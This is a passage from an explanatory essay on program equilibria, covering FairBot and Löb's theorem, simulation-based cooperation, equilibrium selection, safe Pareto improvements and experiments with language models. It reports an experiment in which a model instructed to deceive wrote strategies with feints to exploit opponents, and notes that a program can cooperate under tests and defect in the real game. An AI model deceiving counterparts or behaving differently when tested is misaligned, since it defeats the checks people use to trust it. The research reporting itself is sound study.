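Barasz and colleagues avoid this problem with a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and otherwise defects. No opponent can exploit it, provided that its axioms prove only true statements. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other cooperating first. To see why, let P be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".

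1. If there were a proof of P, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, and P would be true.
2. Anyone can confirm step 1 by reading the two programs. The reasoning is simple enough to carry out within the FairBots' own proof system, which can therefore prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
3. By a result in logic called Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.
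4. So a proof of P exists, and both FairBots find it and cooperate.

The third step relies on Löb's theorem, which says that a proof system of this kind can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can also prove P outright. One might expect it to prove that sentence for every P. But when P is "0 = 1", the sentence amounts to saying that the system is consistent, and Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem generalizes his result. The way the FairBots work makes the sentence provable for the P in this argument, so the system can prove P too.

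Mutual defection would also have been consistent with both programs' rules. The FairBots end up cooperating because they need a proof to cooperate but not to defect. Oesterheld points out that if each program instead cooperates *unless* it can prove that its opponent will defect, the same argument with the two acts exchanged shows that both will defect, even though this rule sounds more generous.

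In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled an open problem about what happens when this generous program meets a FairBot that searches proofs of the same length. If we swap "cooperate" and "defect" in both programs, each turns into the other. The swap also turns every proof into another proof of equal length, so the same searches succeed. The two programs must therefore do opposite things. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and gets 4, while the generous program cooperates and gets 1.

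A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) shows that programs that only search proofs up to a certain length can still cooperate, if the limit is high enough. The two programs can have different limits and be written in different programming languages. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a harder problem, which is that it may be impossible to prove anything about an opponent such as a large neural network.

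FairBot also cooperates with programs that would cooperate no matter what it did. Barasz and colleagues think it should exploit these programs, so they designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a constant defector. PrudentBot therefore behaves much like Danielson's reciprocal cooperator. To prove the second condition, it must also assume, as an extra axiom, that the original axioms are consistent. Without this axiom, it couldn't rule out FairBot finding a faulty proof that a constant defector cooperates.

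### Cooperating by simulation

Oesterheld found a way to simulate the opponent without looping forever. His program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, one may simulate the other, which may simulate the first, and so on, until one cooperates immediately. Every program further up the chain then cooperates too. If ε is 0.01, the chain contains about 99 simulations on average. That is a lot of computation for a result that is certain in advance, although Oesterheld notes that good software could detect the pattern and skip most of it.

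To check that two such programs are in equilibrium, suppose Column submits Oesterheld's program and Row submits one that cooperates with probability c. Column cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c, so Row expects:

2 − c + 2(ε + (1 − ε)c) = 2 + 2ε + c(1 − 2ε)

This rises with c as long as ε is below one half, so Row does best by always cooperating and gets 3. If ε is 0.01, Row would get only 2.02 by always defecting.

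The next table shows what the programs get against one another, with Row's payoff in each cell and ε set at 0.01.

| Row's program | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Oesterheld's | Constant cooperator | Constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.02 | 4 | 2 |
| FairBot | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Oesterheld's | 1.99 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.99 |

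FairBot, PrudentBot and Oesterheld's program cooperate with one another, even though they decide in different ways. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) proves this and shows that any pair of them is in equilibrium if ε is not too large. (PrudentBot has to ignore the small chance that Oesterheld's program will cooperate with a constant defector.) This is much better than the war between cliques, because programmers who have never spoken can choose different methods and still cooperate.

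Oesterheld is less sure than Barasz and colleagues that a program should exploit constant cooperators. He agrees that it would be silly to cooperate with a rock that has "cooperate" written on it. But an opponent might choose at random from a series of programs, where the first always cooperates and each later one cooperates only with those who cooperate with the program before it. A program that exploits the constant cooperator may then lose the cooperation of the others. Whether exploiting a constant cooperator is worthwhile therefore depends on who submitted it and why.

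### Too many equilibria

Program games make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. No program can get more than 2 against one that always defects, so neither player can gain by submitting a different program. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if ordinary players have an equilibrium without randomizing, the programs that always make those equilibrium moves are also in equilibrium, however much the programs can find out about each other.

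There are also many equilibria between mutual defection and full cooperation. In Kosoy's self-modification game, each player chooses a program to replace itself with before playing. One program she considers cooperates with probability p if the other player chose the same program, and otherwise always defects. When both players choose it, each loses p on average by cooperating and gains 2p from the other's cooperation, so each player's expected payoff is 2 − p + 2p = 2 + p. If Row switches to any other program, Column's program defects and Row gets at most 2. The pair is therefore in equilibrium for every p above 0.

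Two players whose programs cooperate 1% of the time get 2.01 each. Both can see that they would get 3 each if they both switched to programs that always cooperate with their own kind. But a player who switches alone gets only 2, because the two programs no longer match.

Suppose Row has narrowed the choice to p = 1 and p = 1/2 and thinks that Column will choose p = 1 with probability x. Choosing p = 1 gives Row an expected payoff of 2 + x, and choosing p = 1/2 gives 2 + (1 − x)/2, so Row should choose p = 1 if x is more than one third. This is the same threshold as in the High and Low game, where Sobel's hyper-rational players couldn't decide. By choosing their own dispositions, the players have turned a game with one bad equilibrium into one with many equilibria, and they need some way to choose the same one. Superrational players would easily choose p = 1, but they would have cooperated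 in the original dilemma anyway.

Tennenholtz proved a general theorem about which payoffs are possible in a program equilibrium. Call a player's *minimax* payoff the most the player can be sure of getting when everyone else tries to keep it as low as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 2, because the worst Column can do to Row is defect. As Cooper and colleagues state it, the theorem says that a set of payoffs is possible if and only if the players can produce it by choosing independently and it gives every player at least the minimax payoff. The programs that achieve this work like CliqueBot. Each does its part in the agreed outcome if the other program has the expected text, and otherwise punishes the other player.

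These equilibria can be very unequal. Oesterheld mentions one in which Row cooperates 60% of the time and Column always cooperates. Column accepts this because Row's program would otherwise always defect.

| Row's chance of cooperating | Column's chance of cooperating | Row gets | Column gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3/5 | 1 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
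| 1/2 | 1 | 3.5 | 2 |

If Row could publish a program before Column, it might choose the one that gives Row 3.4, and Column would do best to go along with it. Competing to publish first would then be another commitment race.

### Kosoy's proposed repair

Kosoy tried to find a principle that would leave only the good equilibria. She assumes that players sometimes choose badly, but less often when the mistake would lower their payoff more. In what she calls a *thermodynamic equilibrium*, each player chooses a strategy with probability proportional to e^(u/T), where u is the strategy's expected payoff and T, the "temperature", measures how random the choice is. For example, a strategy worth 3 is about 7 times as likely as one worth 2 if T is 0.5, and about 22,000 times as likely if T is 0.1. She keeps only the equilibria that are limits of thermodynamic equilibria as T falls to zero.

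Kosoy believes that constant defectors fail the test, but she doesn't prove it. She reasons that some programs do as well as a constant defector against constant defectors and better against other opponents. CliqueBot, for example, gets 3 against another CliqueBot, so a player who thinks there is a small chance of meeting a CliqueBot has a reason to switch. But Kosoy also says that the pairs that cooperate with probability p pass the test for every p above 0, so the test would rule out a payoff of 2 but the players could still get stuck at 2.01.

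To deal with these, Kosoy treats each such program as an infinite tower of threats. The first threat is to defect against anyone who doesn't cooperate with probability p, the second is to defect against anyone who doesn't make the first threat, and so on. If the tower had a top, nobody would have a reason to make the highest threat, so nobody would have a reason to make the one below it.

She therefore cuts off the tower. In the simplest version of the repaired game, players submit rules for responding to the other player's *act*, instead of programs that read each other's text. Every rule must have at least a tiny chance of producing some default act, whatever the other player does. The two rules then respond to each other repeatedly, and the players receive the long-run average payoff.

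Kosoy conjectures that mutual cooperation is then the only outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma that passes her test. Players who reach it follow rules that always answer cooperation with cooperation and nearly always answer defection with defection, with a tiny chance of cooperating instead. If both players start out defecting, one of them will eventually cooperate by chance. They then take turns cooperating while the other defects, until one of them again answers defection with cooperation. Both then cooperate in the same round and keep cooperating from then on.

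Even if the conjecture is true, it covers only the simplest version of one game. Kosoy left open whether taller towers lead to the same outcomes and whether those outcomes are always efficient. She points out that the forgiving rules are not in equilibrium in dilemmas that Sobel called "stretched", where taking turns exploiting each other is better than mutual cooperation. Her repair also depends on limiting what the players can submit. A player who could submit any program, and expected to meet one that cooperates with its own kind 1% of the time, would still do best to submit a copy of it.

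### Does requiring robust programs help?

Kosoy's unwanted equilibria depend on recognizing an identical text, so allowing only programs that respond to what their opponents do might eliminate them. Cooper and colleagues studied what programs can achieve by simulating one another. They wanted to support more equilibria than Oesterheld's original method, which supports only a few and doesn't work well with more than two players. With three, each program has to simulate two others, and each of those has to simulate two more, so the number of simulations can grow without limit.

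A program that sees only the latest moves may also be unable to tell whom to punish. In one of their examples, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives each of the three players 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can take 3 from either of them and give it to the other. If both cooperate and player 1 takes nothing, each player gets 6. If only player 2 defects, player 2 gets 11, and the others can bring this below 6 only if player 3 also defects and player 1 takes 3 from player 2. Player 1 then sees two defectors and has to know which one defected first to punish the right one.

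The new programs solve this by imitating a repeated game. Each uses a sequence of random numbers to determine how many earlier rounds to simulate. It then simulates all the players in those rounds and responds to the whole history. If all the programs have access to the same random numbers, they can reach any payoffs that Tennenholtz's theorem allows, as long as every player gets strictly more than the minimax payoff.

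Without shared random numbers, simulation can't support every equilibrium in Tennenholtz's theorem. But Cooper and colleagues show that it still supports a wide range of them in games where each player's act changes everyone's payoff by a fixed amount, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here. Robust programs therefore make it much easier for strangers to cooperate, but do little to determine which cooperative outcome they reach.

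### Improving on whatever the players choose

Safe Pareto improvements are one way around the selection problem, because they leave nobody worse off whichever equilibrium the players would have chosen. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) constructs them through "renegotiation", in which programs compute what would otherwise have happened and then move to an outcome that is at least as good for everyone.

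In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players could add a clause to their programs that takes effect only if the other program contains it too. Each program first works out what it would have done without the clause, and if both would have defected, both cooperate instead. With this clause, two programs that always defect get 3 each instead of 2. Two of Kosoy's programs with p = 1/2 would both have defected a quarter of the time, so the clause raises their average from 2.5 to 2.75. A player who would have got 4 by exploiting the other still gets 4, so that player has no reason to object.

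The clause can't help the player who gets 1 in that case, because every outcome that is better for that player is worse for the exploiter. In other games, the players may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. Two drivers in Chicken who would otherwise crash both prefer any of the other three outcomes, but each would most like to be the one who goes straight. They still have to negotiate, but they no longer risk a crash if they have also agreed what to do when the negotiation fails.

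The guarantee depends on an assumption about how people would have played. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) describes someone who must choose which of two games Alice and Bob will play tomorrow. Suppose the second game is the same as the first except that every payoff is higher by 1. If Alice and Bob play games with the same structure in the same way, the second game is better for both of them, and the person choosing needn't know which equilibrium they will reach. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) defines this relation between games more generally. It holds when one can match the outcomes of two games with the same structure so that every player gets at least as much in each outcome of the second as in the matching outcome of the first.

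The barrier that stopped cars from crashing in Chicken didn't fit this description. It improved only one outcome, which changed how much risk each driver was willing to take.

### When players can only partly read each other

Real players rarely see each other's full text, so Duclaux and colleagues study programs that receive only partial information about their opponents. Their version of FairBot cooperates if it expects a large enough share of the programs it might be facing to cooperate. It can be wrong about its opponent, so other programs can exploit it.

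Their main theorem on partial information applies when, for both players, every program they could submit has a counterpart that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently. The only equilibrium outcomes without randomizing are then those of the original game, so reading the other program achieves nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player could always replace a cooperative program with a defector that looked the same, so both players defect. Information about a program can support cooperation only if it reveals something about what the program will do.

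Testing a program may not reveal how it will play the real game. If Column observes how Row's program behaves in a few trial situations, Row can submit one that cooperates in those situations and defects in all others. Tests deter this only if the program can't distinguish them from the real game.

The detection also has to be fairly good. If everyone uses a program that cooperates unless it detects that the other program will defect, two of these programs must be more than twice as likely to cooperate with each other as a defector is to exploit one of them. The same requirement applies to Gauthier's constrained maximizers when nearly everyone is one. If the programs mistake a fifth of cooperators for defectors, for example, they need to catch more than 60% of defectors.

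In experiments by Duclaux and colleagues, greater transparency increased both the cooperation that could survive in equilibrium and the cooperation that emerged in populations where the more successful programs spread. The researchers don't claim that more information always helps, because it can change how the programs behave as well as what they can detect.

### Language models that write and read strategies

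For a long time, reading the other program helped little in practice in program games. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), the three best programs in a 2013 tournament ignored their opponents' code and played randomly. Oesterheld recalls another early tournament in which many programs looked for particular words in the opponent's text. He thinks the winner contained the right words but defected anyway, like an impostor among constrained maximizers.

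Language models can now predict some programs' behavior by reading their code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave several models 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and asked whether each program would cooperate ten times in a row with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers had removed comments and informative class names, and 84.2% of the time after they had replaced every name with a meaningless string. The models were less accurate on programs that made random choices. It is also much easier to predict how a program will act against a constant cooperator than against a program that is itself trying to read its opponent.

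Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had a language model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. In each of ten rounds, both players wrote a program for a ten-move Prisoner's Dilemma after seeing the other's code from the previous round. The researchers told some players just to maximize their payoffs, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it would help. Only the deceptive players wrote programs with feints, and they tried to exploit their opponents most often, but they didn't do much better than those opponents. This is mildly encouraging for anyone worried about impostors, but the players met repeatedly and could retaliate, so the experiment doesn't show how deceptive players would do in a single meeting.

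Glass replaced the code with ordinary English. Each strategy in his tournament is a short document that says when to share a sum of 60 and when to keep it all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads two of these documents and decides whether the first strategy would share with the second. Each strategy plays both roles against every strategy, including itself. Glass assumes that extra money is worth less to those who already have more, which makes each pair of decisions a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of about 7.55, 6.87, 4.11 and 3.43.

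"Mirror", which shares with exactly those who would share with it, did best of the nine strategies. It scored 59.1 in total, compared with 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for always taking. When two Mirrors meet, sharing and taking are both consistent with their rule, and the language model chose sharing. Glass attributes this choice to the model, not the strategy. Two other language models each agreed with at least 78 of the 81 decisions, so the scores don't depend much on which of the three is used. They do depend on which strategies Glass included and on his payoffs, under which sharing gives the other player about five times what it takes from the sharer, compared with twice in the dilemma used here.

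Everyone always taking is still an equilibrium, because nobody can gain by changing alone. Glass dismisses it for a reason much like Kosoy's. One of the other strategies does at least as well as constant taking against all nine strategies and better against some, so anyone who thinks any of the nine might turn up shouldn't submit constant taking. But Glass accepts that this argument holds only for a given list of strategies, because someone could always write a new one that recognizes a particular strategy and punishes it.

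Glass then simulated a population in which successful strategies became more common. When he made this selection strong, the population could settle into either of two cooperative outcomes. About 80% of his random starting populations ended in the first, where many players take from those who always share, because constant sharers make exploitation profitable. Constant sharers nearly disappear in this outcome. The rest ended in the second, where constant sharers survive because some players protect them by taking from anyone who would take from them.
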